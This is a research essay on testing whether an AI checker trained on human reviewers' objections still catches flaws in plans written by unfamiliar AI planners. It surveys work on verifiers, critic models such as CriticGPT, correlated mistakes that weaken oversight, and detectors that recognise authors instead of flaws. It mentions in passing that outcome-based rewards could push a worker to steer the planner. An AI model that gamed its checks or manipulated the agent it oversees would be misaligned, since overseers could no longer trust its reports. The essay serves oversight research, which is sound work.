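Unlike a surface cue, a contradiction is a real mistake, so a checker that catches only contradictions does detect flaws. But better authors make such mistakes less often. In the database migration, a weak planner might write a plan that deletes the old copy in step 4 and then asks for a comparison with it in step 5. A strong planner might write a plan whose steps are all consistent, but which relies on nightly backups of customer records that the company doesn't make. Rewording the second plan wouldn't make its flaw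 easier to find.

When Zhou and colleagues used checkers to filter out wrong answers by strong authors, GPT-4o improved the results only slightly more than a model with 7 billion parameters did. On hard mathematics problems, the better checkers levelled off at about 65% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. These models are now old, and a current one would find many of the problems easy. But planners have improved too, and the worker's ability matters relative to the planner's.

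Fewer flawed plans may get through even when recall is lower, because better planners write fewer of them. In the test by He and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 51 faulty plans and GPT-5-mini wrote 5. If a worker caught 68% of the first group and 17% of the second, it would miss about 16 flawed plans by the weaker planner and about 4 by the stronger one. The work as a whole would be safer with the stronger planner, but mainly because that planner wrote fewer flawed plans. The worker would stop only about one of them, compared with about 35 by the weaker planner. The recall rates come from unrelated tasks, so this is only an illustration.

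The checkers in this experiment had instructions to check but no training on human objections. Such training might teach a worker to look for the less obvious mistakes that good authors make, if reviewers noticed those mistakes and wrote them down.

### Human labels and unfamiliar AI authors

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published the PRM800K dataset with their paper *Let's Verify Step by Step*. It contains about 800,000 human labels, each marking one step of a math solution as good, bad or neutral. OpenAI's own models wrote the solutions.

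*ProcessBench* (2024), by Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba, can be used to test such labels on other authors. It contains 3,400 solutions by Qwen and Llama models, in which human experts marked the first wrong step, if any. A checker has to find that step or recognise that the solution is sound. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and on sound ones, so a checker that objects to everything gets zero.

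Zheng and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on PRM800K, and it averaged 56.5 out of 100. The best of the other trained checkers they compared, several of which had learned from automatic labels, scored 42.1. So human judgments of one company's models were useful for checking the work of other companies' models. It is unclear how much the change of author lowered the score, because there was no matching test on solutions by OpenAI's models. The problems changed too, and the checker's score fell from 68.2 on school-level problems to 44.3 on the hardest set.

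Later models scored higher than the one trained on human labels. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 87.9 with only a prompt. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang and colleagues trained another model with 7 billion parameters, which scored 73.5. They trained it on solutions by Qwen models and kept a label only when an automatic estimate and an AI judge agreed. Some of the improvement may come from training on authors closer to those in the test, but the labels and the amount of data also differed.

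Applying this to plans means allowing for two differences. First, a label such as "step 4 is wrong" locates the error but, unlike an objection, gives no reason. Second, a wrong step in a proof is usually wrong because of earlier steps, whereas deleting the old copy is wrong because of a later check.

### Recognising the author instead of the flaw

A checker might also learn what a particular author's bad work looks like. Duan and Li (2026), in *TADDLE*, looked for this in detectors of poor peer reviews. They told AI models to review papers in nine roles, three competent and six each with a particular failing, such as misreading the paper or being hostile. Experts then labelled 1,800 of the reviews, and the detectors trained mainly on labelled reviews written by three models.

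Duan and Li tested the detectors on about 900 reviews by each of two models that hadn't written any of the training reviews, Llama 3.3-70B and MiniMax-M2.5. They also tested them on papers from two other conferences. They had no expert labels for these reviews, so they measured how well a detector separated the roles:

Δ = (share of reviews in poor roles that it flags) − (share of reviews in competent roles that it flags)

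A perfect detector would score 1 and a useless one 0. The table shows some of the results. TADDLE, Duan and Li's own system, uses separate tools to check the review's claims against the paper, classify errors, look for useful advice and assess tone. RottenReviews is an earlier family of detectors for human-written reviews. Longformer and BigBird are older language models for long texts. All of these were trained on the new data except Qwen3.5-Plus, which was given only a few examples in its prompt.

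| Detector | ICML papers | NeurIPS papers | Reviews by Llama 3.3-70B | Reviews by MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TADDLE | 0.453 | 0.418 | 0.427 | 0.281 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.426 | 0.387 | 0.415 | 0.222 |
| Longformer | 0.289 | 0.277 | 0.344 | 0.227 |
| BigBird | 0.285 | 0.242 | 0.024 | 0.057 |
| RottenReviews, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | 0.352 | 0.367 | 0.006 | 0.180 |
| RottenReviews, random forest | 0.216 | 0.206 | −0.049 | 0.085 |
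| RottenReviews, XGBoost | 0.189 | 0.216 | −0.060 | 0.063 |

Duan and Li argue that the two detectors with negative scores had learned to recognize patterns of the models that wrote the training reviews instead of the defects. The minus signs alone are weak evidence, because with roughly 300 competent and 600 poor reviews a useless detector could score that low by chance. The fine-tuned Llama-3-8B provides stronger evidence, because it separated good reviews from bad ones fairly well when the conference changed, but not at all when Llama 3.3-70B wrote the reviews. BigBird's results were similar. Both detectors seem to have learned something that depended on the author.

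TADDLE kept most of its score with Llama 3.3-70B, though less with MiniMax-M2.5. Duan and Li attribute this to its checking of claims against the paper, but Longformer also held up without a separate checking step. On a smaller test with expert labels, removing the fact-checking tool lowered TADDLE's F1 score, which combines recall with the accuracy of its flags, from 0.82 to 0.74. Removing the tool that looks for bias and tone lowered it further, to 0.68. Tone is a valid signal in reviews because a hostile tone is itself a defect there, but in a plan it would usually be only a surface cue.

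That smaller test is encouraging for training on human judgments. The 90 reviews came from DeepSeek V3.2, another model the system hadn't trained on, and TADDLE caught about 75% of those that experts considered poor while flagging only about 3% of the sound ones. But only 28 reviews were poor, and the training and test reviews came from the same nine roles, so the kinds of flaws stayed roughly the same when the author changed. With an AI planner, both may change, and the worker would have to write an objection instead of choosing a label.

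Saunders and colleagues noticed a similar risk with human authors. Their models were better at giving a yes-or-no verdict on a summary than at naming a valid and serious flaw in it, and the gap didn't close in larger models. One explanation is that the models recognised flaws they couldn't put into words. The paper also mentions that a model might recognise a summary's writer by style and guess that this person's summaries tend to be bad. A worker could do the same with colleagues whose plans often drew objections, but that wouldn't help with a stranger's plan.

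### Does it help to reason in words?

A worker could score a plan directly or write out its reasoning first. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares these approaches in critics that read part of a mathematical solution and predict whether the model writing it will reach the right answer. One critic outputs a number directly, while the other first writes about the problem's difficulty, the progress so far and any errors, then gives a score from 0 to 10.

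Both critics trained on DeepScaleR problems. The table shows their mean squared error (lower is better) on similar problems and on three other sets.

| Test problems | Score only | Reasoning first | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (as in training) | 0.0666 | 0.0531 | 20.3% |
| Math500 (easier mathematics) | 0.1311 | 0.0796 | 39.3% |
| AIME24 (harder mathematics) | 0.0524 | 0.0249 | 52.5% |
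| GPQA (science) | 0.0583 | 0.0300 | 48.5% |

The advantage of reasoning was larger on all three unfamiliar sets. Shan and colleagues conclude that the critic uses reasoning patterns that transfer. In one of their examples, the solution was on track until it dismissed a valid answer. The reasoning critic identified that mistake and lowered its estimate from 0.6 to 0.1.

This experiment changed the problems but kept the same author, so it gives little direct evidence about a new planner. Knowing the author may matter. With no special training for the task, GPT-5's error fell from 0.164 to 0.129 when its prompt included the author's size and average success rate. The trained critic reached 0.051 with the same information. But predicting success is different from finding a flaw. A weak author may fail after a sound start and a strong one may recover from a mistake, whereas a worker should object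 to deleting the only copy of the records whoever wrote the plan.

The critics also learned from results. The reasoning critic earned more reward the closer its prediction came to what happened, and review records don't provide that signal. They may not include the reasoning behind an objection either. An engineer who writes "swap steps 4 and 5" has usually thought about what happens if the copy is faulty, but the imitator trains only on her conclusion. No one has tested whether a worker trained on such conclusions would transfer better if it reasoned first.

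Reasoning can also create false objections. Zhou and colleagues found that checkers often solve the problem themselves and compare their answer with the solution they are checking. On hard problems, the checker had made a mistake in its own working in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a correct solution. A worker might likewise draft its own migration and object wherever the planner's version differs. An unfamiliar planner's version would differ in more places, and many of those differences could be harmless.

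### Mistakes that the planner and worker share

If the planner and the worker are built on similar models, the worker may believe the same false thing that led the planner astray. Goel and colleagues studied such overlaps in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They needed a measure that doesn't call two models similar just because both are usually right. Its basic form is

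similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, they should agree on 82% of the questions, because both are right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5, and the two models share more than half of their mistakes. The full measure uses the probabilities the models give to each option instead of only their final answers.

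Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for the models' accuracy. They also found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes. A developer who replaces both the planner and the worker with better models might therefore get plans with fewer mistakes, but the worker might miss a larger share of them.

If a worker shares a false belief with the planner, its recall could fall a lot, even if the style of the plans stays the same. A worker that normally catches 80% of flaws would miss 40 in a set of 200 plans with one flaw each. If half of those flaws came from the shared belief and the worker missed them all, it would miss those 100 plus 20 of the others, and its recall would fall to 40%.

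Shared mistakes may also have contributed to the most dramatic figure from Zhou and colleagues, where a Qwen checker rejected only 17% of wrong solutions by a Qwen author. They can't be the whole explanation, since checkers from other model families also did worse with stronger authors. But Zhou and colleagues cite related work by Lu and colleagues, who found that checking works particularly well when the author and checker come from different families. Singh and colleagues avoided training any judge on its own answers because they expected models to have trouble evaluating their own work.

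A worker can still be useful when it shares an origin with the planner. Saunders and colleagues trained the same model to write summaries and to criticise them, so that the critic would know whatever the author knew. Its critiques helped people find flaws in its summaries. Larger models also wrote more helpful critiques of their own work, even though that work was harder to criticise. A model can make a slip while writing and notice it while reading, and the early deletion might well be such a slip. But if the planner mistakenly believed that the copying tool transfers customers' uploaded files as well as the tables, a worker built on the same model would probably believe it too and find nothing wrong with the plan.

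Training on human objections could correct some of these beliefs. If colleagues once made the same assumption about the copying tool and a reviewer corrected them, the worker can learn the correction from the records. But if only AI models make the assumption, reviewers of the old plans had no reason to mention it. Goel and colleagues didn't test judges trained on human objections, so nobody knows how many shared mistakes such training would remove.

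## How can transfer to a new planner be tested?

The studies of summaries and mathematics couldn't always establish why a checker did worse on a new author's work. A team with its own review records is better able to find out, because it chooses the worker's training plans and can edit the test plans. Finding enough flawed plans takes the most work.

### Hold out whole planners

The team first trains the imitator on objections to human-written plans, leaving out every plan by certain planners. Holding out a random tenth of the plans wouldn't be enough, because the imitator would see plans by the same people in training and in the test, and could benefit from knowing their habits. Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026) took a similar precaution in *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction*. Their Causal Plan benchmark uses videos of physical tasks such as cooking to test whether AI models understand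 how one step makes the next possible, and they put everything from the same video in either the training set or the test set. All drafts of a plan should also go in the same set.

Three groups then write plans for the same list of jobs: colleagues whose earlier plans are in the training data, people whose work the reviewers never saw, and AI systems. Using the same jobs prevents differences in job difficulty from being mistaken for differences between authors. If recall falls as much on the unfamiliar people's plans as on the AI-written ones, the worker probably depends on knowing its colleagues' plans, and training it on AI-written prose might not help much. The AI systems should include one built on the worker's own model, which may share the worker's false beliefs, and one from another model family.

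After seeing some results, the team will want to adjust the worker's prompt or settings. The team needs a separate planner for this, because tuning the worker on the planners used in the final test would inflate the final result.

### Four versions of each plan

An editor turns each test plan into four versions, with the flaw present or absent and a familiar surface cue present or absent. In the database migration, the flaw could be deleting the old copy before checking the new one, and the cue could be rushed wording. The table shows how often four kinds of worker would object to each version. It uses the error rates from the hypothetical records, where the check detects the wrong order in 90% of plans that have it and falsely reports it in 5% of the others. It also assumes workers always recognise rushed wording.

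| Version of the plan | Flaw detector | Cue copier | Mixture: objects when both signs are present | Mixture: objects when either sign is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes before checking, rushed wording | 90% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Deletes before checking, careful wording | 90% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Checks before deleting, rushed wording | 5% | 100% | 5% | 100% |
| Checks before deleting, careful wording | 5% | 0% | 0% | 5% |

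Testing only the top and bottom versions would reveal almost nothing, because all four workers object to at least 90% of the top versions and at most 5% of the bottom ones. Ordinary held-out records are mostly these two versions.

A real worker will probably fall somewhere between the columns, and the team should report all four of its objection rates. Reporting only the average effects of the flaw and the cue would hide an important difference. On average, the wrong order raises the objection rate of both mixtures by 42.5 percentage points, and rushed wording raises it by 47.5 points for one and 52.5 for the other. Yet the first mixture accepts every carefully worded plan with the flaw, while the second objects to every rushed plan without it.

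Testing transfer also requires finding out which cues the records contain. One way is to train a simple classifier to predict objections from features such as length, typos and the department's template, and then test the features that predict best, although any cue that nobody thinks of will remain untested.

Editing can create a cue, since an altered passage may not fit the text around it. The editor can reduce this problem by planting a flaw in a sound plan for half of the sets and repairing a flawed plan for the other half. Signs of editing will then be about equally common in sound and flawed plans. A second person should check the edits. Dycke and Gurevych asked researchers to check their edited papers, and the researchers judged only 79.4% of the edits to be minimal. Dycke and Gurevych also recommend averaging results over several harmless rewordings, because the reviews in their experiment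 varied a lot after edits that shouldn't have mattered.

To isolate the effect of an AI planner's style, the editor can rewrite a colleague's flawed plan in the AI planner's format without changing what any step does. If the worker named the flaw in the original plan but not in the rewritten one, the format probably caused the miss, because the flaw and the job haven't changed.

### What counts as finding the flaw

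A worker that objects to step 4 may have noticed that the check comes too late, or it may object to deletions in general. So an objection should count towards recall only if it names the faulty step and gives the right reason. "Don't delete the old copy in step 4, because nobody has checked the new one yet" would count. "Deleting customer data is risky, please reconsider" is too vague. "Swap steps 4 and 5" wouldn't count either, because it gives no reason, although the planner could act on it. The team may want to count such commands separately, since a worker trained on newer records could produce many of them.

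One task in the Causal Plan benchmark is a useful model for this kind of scoring. The AI model receives a video of a job's first steps, the job's goal and a proposed continuation with one planted flaw. For full credit, it must identify the wrong step and the type of flaw, give a reason that supports the diagnosis, and correct the sequence with a minimal repair. It loses credit for rewriting the whole plan, introducing a new error or dropping a necessary part of the job. A response that points to a problem in roughly the right place, but doesn't clearly diagnose and repair the flaw, gets at most a quarter of the credit.

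GPT-6 Astra scored 39.8 out of 100 on this task, and an 8-billion-parameter model that Lu and colleagues trained on similar material scored 41.8. These scores average partial credit, so they aren't recall rates. There is no false-objection rate, because all 100 plans in the task have a flaw.

It makes sense to score the worker's repair separately from whether it found the flaw. Suppose the worker correctly explains why step 4 is too early, but recommends keeping the old copy forever. It has found the flaw, but its repair leaves customer data on a server that the company wanted to clear. The planner can choose a better repair once it knows why the step is too early.

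An AI judge can do much of the scoring. Lu and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol and compared its scores with those of three experts on 900 responses to six types of open question. The two sets of scores correlated strongly (0.835), but the AI judge's were about 3 points higher on average. One recurring disagreement was over incomplete repairs. People should therefore check a sample of the judge's decisions, including some of the objections it counted as correct.

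Scoring is easier when someone has written down the flaw beforehand. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to criticise code written by ChatGPT. Their raters agreed more about whether a critique named a known bug than about whether it was comprehensive or included trivial complaints. The raters didn't know whether a person or a model had written each critique. Whoever scores the workers' objections should likewise have a description of each flaw but not know which worker made the objection.

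Recall is hard to interpret without the false-objection rate. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a bug, but also more likely to include a trivial complaint or an invented problem. A worker that raises five objections to every flawed plan can get full credit for recall even if only one objection per plan is right, so the team should also count wrong objections to flawed plans, or limit the number of objections per plan. Someone should also read the objections to supposedly sound plans, since a few may identify flaws that the editor missed.

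### Planted and natural flaws

When a team plants flaws, it knows exactly what they are and can make as many as it needs, but they may differ from the mistakes a planner makes on its own. McAleese and colleagues tested their critics on both planted and natural bugs. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one as if they had found it in a code review. The contractors were also asked to check that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. For the natural bugs, the team used ChatGPT's own mistakes that a human rater had already noticed and described.

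The inserted bugs were more severe on average than the natural ones. They were also harder for people to find, which is unsurprising because someone had already found every natural bug in the set. Neither set includes natural bugs that people overlook, which may be the ones a team most needs an AI worker to find.

Most of CriticGPT's training data contained inserted bugs. Compared with ChatGPT, its basic version did better on inserted bugs than on natural ones, and it learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. A team that planted mostly ordering mistakes and kept the worker that found the most of them could likewise end up with one that rarely mentions a missing backup.

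The training carried over to natural bugs to some extent. McAleese and colleagues also compared CriticGPT with a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training, and CriticGPT found more of the natural bugs while making fewer false claims. In an automated evaluation, critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse on both sets. CriticGPT learned through reinforcement learning from human ratings of its critiques, not by imitating human objections, and the programs were short. The experiment is a good reason to test a worker on both kinds of flaw, but not a basis for predicting how large the difference would be for plans.

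McAleese and colleagues also trained classifiers to detect whether someone had tampered with a program. Small models did poorly, so the inserted bugs weren't trivial to spot. A team could run a similar check by shuffling the steps within each of its test plans before giving them to a classifier. If the classifier can still identify the plans with the early deletion, the edits have left traces unrelated to the order of the steps.

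An engineer can combine the advantages of both kinds by taking a plan with a natural flaw and repairing it with the smallest possible change. The original and repaired plans form a counterfactual pair, and the editor then only has to add or remove the surface cue to complete the four versions. This works only for flaws that someone has already found.

### How to label natural flaws

One way to find natural flaws is to simulate the plan on a copy of the system with invented customers. The team should make step 3 lose some records on purpose and see whether anyone can still restore them at the end. Otherwise, the team could easily miss the flaw, because a copying tool that loses records in 2% of runs has only a 64% chance of losing any in 50 runs. A simulation also misses anything its builders left out, such as customers who correct their addresses during the copying or a company's intention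 to switch off the new server next month.

Executing the plan for real includes such circumstances, but it shows only one course of events. A plan that deletes the old copy too early will succeed whenever the new copy happens to be complete, and a sound plan can fail because a disk breaks. The team also cannot risk executing a plan when a flaw could do serious harm. For safer jobs, the team can locate a faulty step more easily by running one step at a time and inspecting its output, as the planning interface by He and colleagues allows. The team should use the results only to label test plans. If the results determined which objections the worker learned from, the training would reward outcomes after all.

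Experts can judge things that a simulation doesn't cover, such as whether the plan does what the manager wanted. They shouldn't know who wrote the plan, because people seem to review AI-written work differently. Removing the author's name isn't enough if the format reveals that an AI wrote the plan, so someone may have to convert all the plans to one format without repairing any faulty links.

Experts also approve flawed work. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT's answers that a first rater had called flawless. In 24% of the cases where it reported a problem, a person who reviewed the answer with the critique judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which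 CriticGPT reported a problem, and a critique may persuade a rater of a problem that isn't there. Still, one expert's approval doesn't seem enough to call a plan sound.

If two experts review the plans independently, the team can estimate how many flaws both missed. Suppose one finds 40 flaws and the other finds 35, with 28 in common, for a total of 47 different flaws. The second expert found 28 of the first expert's 40, or 70%. If her 35 flaws are also 70% of all the flaws, there are 50 in total and both experts missed three. This assumes that a flaw one expert overlooks is no harder for the other to find. In practice it often is harder, so both experts probably missed more than three.

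Flaws that a simulation reveals but the experts missed may be the most informative, because the four-version test can't detect a worker that only predicts what reviewers would say. The team should report recall on these flaws separately.

### Why recall fell

Suppose the worker finds 68% of the flaws in colleagues' plans but only 25% of those in a new AI planner's. The planner may make more of the mistakes that the worker was always bad at finding, or the worker may have become worse at finding the same kinds. The team can separate these effects by recording the type of each flaw (two types in this example).

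| Type of flaw | Share of colleagues' flaws | Recall on colleagues' plans | Share of the new planner's flaws | Recall on the new planner's plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in the wrong order | 80% | 0.8 | 30% | 0.6 |
| Wrong links between steps | 20% | 0.2 | 70% | 0.1 |
| Both types | 100% | 0.68 | 100% | 0.25 |

Total recall is the average of the recall for each type, weighted by how common the type is. For colleagues' plans, that is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the worker had kept its old recall for each type, its total recall on the new planner's plans would have been 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. The new mix of flaws therefore accounts for 0.30 of the fall, from 0.68 to 0.38, and worse detection within the types accounts for the remaining 0.13. In general,

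fall in recall = Σₖ (wₖ − w′ₖ)·rₖ + Σₖ w′ₖ·(rₖ − r′ₖ)

Here wₖ is the share of flaws of type k, rₖ is the recall for that type, and the dashes mark the values for the new planner.

The split depends on which change the team considers first. With the old mix and the new recall rates, total recall would be 0.50, so worse detection would account for 0.18 of the fall and the new mix for 0.25. The new mix is the larger cause in either order, but reporting only the split of 0.30 and 0.13 would be misleading.

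The two causes need different remedies. If the mix of flaw types has changed, the worker probably needs more examples of wrong links. If the worker has become worse at finding flaws within a type, it may have relied on surface cues that the new planner's plans lack, which the four-version test can help confirm. But the new planner's ordering mistakes may also be harder to find, for instance because the misordered steps are further apart.

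Some flaws may belong to a type that never occurred in the records, such as relying on a nightly backup that doesn't exist. The formula can't handle these because they have no old recall rate, so the team should leave them out of the split and report them separately. They are the best evidence of whether the worker has learned to look for flaws in general, since it can't have copied the objection from the records. But there may be few of them, and if the worker finds 3 of 20, its true recall for such flaws could plausibly be from about 5% to 36%. The team should define the types before it sees the results, because a narrow enough definition can make almost any flaw look new.

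### How many plans the test needs

A team that wants to detect a fall in recall from 70% to 55% can calculate the number of flawed plans it needs from each group of planners:

n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.70, p₂ is 0.55 and p̄ is their average, 0.625. The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning a real fall of this size has an 80% chance of producing a significant result. The formula gives about 163 flawed plans per group.

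In the test by He and colleagues, 2.5% of GPT-5-mini's plans were flawed. At that rate, the team has to collect and label about 6,500 plans to find 163 flawed ones. At GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of 51 in 200, it would need only about 640. Measuring a similar fall for a single type of flaw takes more plans. If that type makes up 30% of the flaws, the team would need almost 22,000 plans from a planner with GPT-5-mini's flaw rate.

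Harder jobs would produce more flawed plans, but the flaws might not be typical of the worker's everyday jobs. The team could also use an AI checker to select suspicious plans for closer inspection. This might collect mainly the flaws that AI checkers can find, and so overestimate the worker's recall.

The four-version test needs fewer plans because it compares versions of the same plan. Suppose that in 25% of the plans, tidying the prose makes the worker miss a flaw it had found, and in 10% it makes the worker find a flaw it had missed. Recall again falls by 15 percentage points, but about 120 plans, each in two versions, are enough to detect the drop. These percentages are guesses, so the team should run a small trial before choosing a sample size.

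Plans by the same author tend to resemble each other, so 163 plans by one person are weaker evidence about unfamiliar people than 163 plans by different people. If each person writes 16 flawed plans and results on the same person's plans have a correlation of 0.05, the team would need 1.75 times as many flawed plans, or about 285 from 18 people. Even thousands of plans by one AI system only show how well the worker transfers to that system.

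### Baselines

Comparing the worker with simple alternatives, such as a worker that never objects, helps to interpret its results. With the planner whose plans are flawed 2.5% of the time, a worker that never objects would judge 97.5% of the plans correctly but have zero recall, so overall accuracy is a poor measure here.

A worker that always objects with a vague warning also has zero recall, because it never gives the right reason. It could do better by always raising the most common flaw. In the two-type example, if the plans were similar enough for one objection to fit them all, this would find up to 80% of the flaws in colleagues' plans and up to 30% of those in the new planner's, but the worker's false-objection rate would be 100%.

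The team can build a system that sees only who wrote the plan and repeats the objection that this person's plans drew most often. Its score shows how much a worker could achieve by guessing the author. If the worker does no better than this system on colleagues' plans, it may not be analysing the plans at all. The team can also hide a plan's steps but leave its title and template. Lu and colleagues similarly removed the videos from their benchmark. Average scores on four-option multiple-choice questions were then between 22% and 26%, about what guessing would give.

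The most important baseline is the same model without training on human objections, told to check the plan for flaws. Suppose the trained worker finds 70% of the flaws in colleagues' plans but only 55% of those in the new planner's, while the untrained model finds 60% and 50%. The untrained model never learned from colleagues' plans, so its 10-point drop suggests that the new planner's flaws are harder to find. Perhaps only 5 points of the trained worker's 15-point drop are due to poor transfer. Its lead over the untrained model also shrinks from 10 points to 5, so training on human objections helps only half as much with the new planner.

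### An earlier test bed

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) studied transfer in models that choose which of two responses better follows an instruction. They wanted to know how such models would behave where people can't check the answers. Nobody can measure that directly, so they created 69 distribution shifts with known answers, hoping the results would be a guide to the cases nobody can check.

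In one of the better results, a model trained on programming instructions chose the better response to questions on US history 84% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Clymer and colleagues also wrote examples to test what the models had learned. In one, the instruction is to name an animal that barks and not to answer in capitals, even though using capitals would earn $100. Models trained on ordinary examples often failed such tests. They seemed to choose the response that read more like typical internet text, which in ordinary examples is usually also the one that follows the instruction.

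The same could happen with a worker. It might do well on an unfamiliar planner's plans for an unfamiliar kind of job only because the cues and the flaws still occur together there. So even with a big change of author or subject, the test still needs versions of the plans in which either the cue or the flaw appears without the other. On the 15 hardest shifts, which became the GENIES benchmark, even the better training methods were close to or below chance in six cases.

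Clymer and colleagues also tried to distinguish failed transfer from a lack of ability. They divided a model's accuracy on the new cases by the accuracy of a copy trained on such cases, which served as an estimate of what the model was capable of. A second measure first subtracts the accuracy of the untrained model:

(S − Z) / T

S is the accuracy of the model trained on the old cases, Z is the accuracy of the untrained model, and T is the accuracy of the copy trained on the new cases. For the worker, the team can replace accuracy with recall, the share of flaws found. If a copy trained on reviews of the new planner's plans finds 75% of the flaws and the worker finds 55%, the worker achieves 73% of what seems possible. But the untrained model already finds 50%, so the second measure is only 0.07. The worker is then reasonably good at finding the new planner's flaws, but little of that ability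 comes from training on objections to colleagues' plans.

If the copy learns the new planner's surface cues, it may overstate what the model can do. Clymer and colleagues removed such cues from some of their data for this reason. Their models were much weaker than current ones and only chose between two finished responses, so their test design is probably more useful to a team today than their scores.

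### Flaws that no assessor can recognise

A new planner may make mistakes that no expert notices and no simulation reveals. The team would count these plans as sound, so the measured recall would be too high. Suppose the worker finds 110 of 200 known flaws, or 55%. If the plans contain another 50 flaws that nobody recognised and the worker missed them all, its true recall is 44%. If the worker did find one of them, it would get no credit, and the team would probably count its objection as false.

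Following the reasoning behind GENIES, the team can test a similar situation in which it does know the answers. It could train a worker only on junior engineers' reviews, then test it on flaws that only senior engineers or a simulation can find.

McAleese and colleagues tried something comparable with difficult programming problems. They generated many solutions and paired one that passed the automatic tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which was correct, without running the code. They struggled on the harder problems, and critiques by an early version of the AI critic didn't help them significantly. The researchers could still measure this failure because the automatic tests provided the right answer. A test with plans could have experts read only the text while the team uses a simulation to determine the answer.

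If a worker does well in several of these tests, it's more plausible that it would also find flaws that nobody on the team can recognise. But the comparison becomes less reliable as AI planners improve, because the planners' remaining flaws may have little in common with those that junior engineers miss and senior engineers find.

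## What could improve transfer without rewarding outcomes?

If a worker misses many flaws in a new planner's plans, developers could change which plans the worker trains on, what its records contain, or what it does before objecting. These changes don't reward outcomes as long as nothing that happens after an objection affects which objections the worker learns to write. Developers could also reward objections after which the work went well, but that would bring back the incentive to steer the planner.

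### Reviews of the new planner's plans

Experts can review plans by the new planner, and the team can retrain the worker on old and new records together. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) developed a version of this for programs that learn by copying an expert, such as one that steers a car in a racing game. Their algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), first trains the program on the expert's own driving. Then the program drives, the expert says what she would have done in each situation it reached, and the program retrains on all the examples so far. As the cycle repeats, the training data covers more of the situations the program meets.

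Copying the expert only in her own situations can go badly wrong over many steps, because one mistake leads to situations the program never trained on. If it errs with probability ε in the expert's situations, it can make up to T²ε mistakes on average over T steps. For an error rate of 1% and 50 steps, that is 25 mistakes. For DAgger, Ross and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions and after enough rounds,

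cost(program) ≤ cost(expert) + u·T·ε′ + a constant

Here ε′ is the error rate of the best available program on all the collected situations, and u is the most one mistake can add to the total cost. If u is 1 and ε′ is 1%, the middle term is only 0.5.

A worker that judges one finished plan meets unfamiliar cases mainly because the planner has changed, although its earlier objections also affect the revised plans it sees. DAgger's principle that the expert should label the cases the learner meets still applies. The reviewers should therefore review both the new planner's first drafts and the revisions it makes in response to the worker.

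The formula also shows the method's limit, because it measures the program against the expert. If reviewers overlook wrong links between steps, a worker that copies the reviewers perfectly will overlook those links too, however many rounds the team runs. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, judges that learned by imitation also improved very little when they were retrained on a stronger author's answers.

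Collecting objections can take a lot of reviewing time when flaws are rare. If 2.5% of the new planner's plans are flawed and each review takes 20 minutes, collecting objections to 200 flawed plans takes almost 2,700 hours. The team may have to repeat this for the next planner.

If reviewers write their objections before anyone carries out the plan, no later results enter the training. The team could also select plans for review because they had failed, as long as the reviewers didn't know about the failures. This would change which plans the worker sees, but not what a reviewer says about a given plan. A reviewer who knew that a plan had caused records to go missing would look for the cause, so the result would influence her objection.

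### Pairs of plans with and without the flaw

In the hypothetical set of 1,000 plans, 82% of the rushed plans had the flaw, compared with 2.6% of the carefully worded ones. An editor could repair the 200 flawed plans without changing their writing style, and the team could add the repaired versions to the training data. But 45% of the rushed plans and 2.5% of the careful ones would still be flawed, so wording would still predict the flaw. It would stop doing so if the editor also added the flaw to copies of the 800 sound plans, or if the team trained only on the 200 flawed plans and their repaired versions, because half of the plans with each kind of wording would then be flawed. Since only 20% of real plans are flawed, the worker might object too readily unless the team corrects for the difference.

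For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid people to turn positive film reviews into negative ones, and the reverse, without unnecessary changes. In the original reviews, the word "horror" was more common in negative reviews and "romantic" in positive ones. People had no reason to change such words when editing, so the words no longer predicted the opinion once the data included both versions.

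BERT, an early language model, learned from either 3,400 original reviews or 3,400 reviews split equally between originals and edited versions. The mixture lowered its accuracy on original reviews from 90.2% to 88.5%, but raised it on edited ones from 86.1% to 95.1%. It also raised accuracy on reviews by other authors about other subjects, from 80.0% to 85.1% for Amazon products and from 85.3% to 89.4% for Yelp. Each edit took about five minutes, though an engineer would probably need longer to edit a plan. The whole project, which also covered pairs of sentences, cost $10,778.

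Film reviews are now an easy case. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model classified both versions correctly in 87.7% of pairs from a published set of edited reviews. Flaws in plans are harder to find because they may depend on several steps, while the opinion in a review is usually visible in single phrases.

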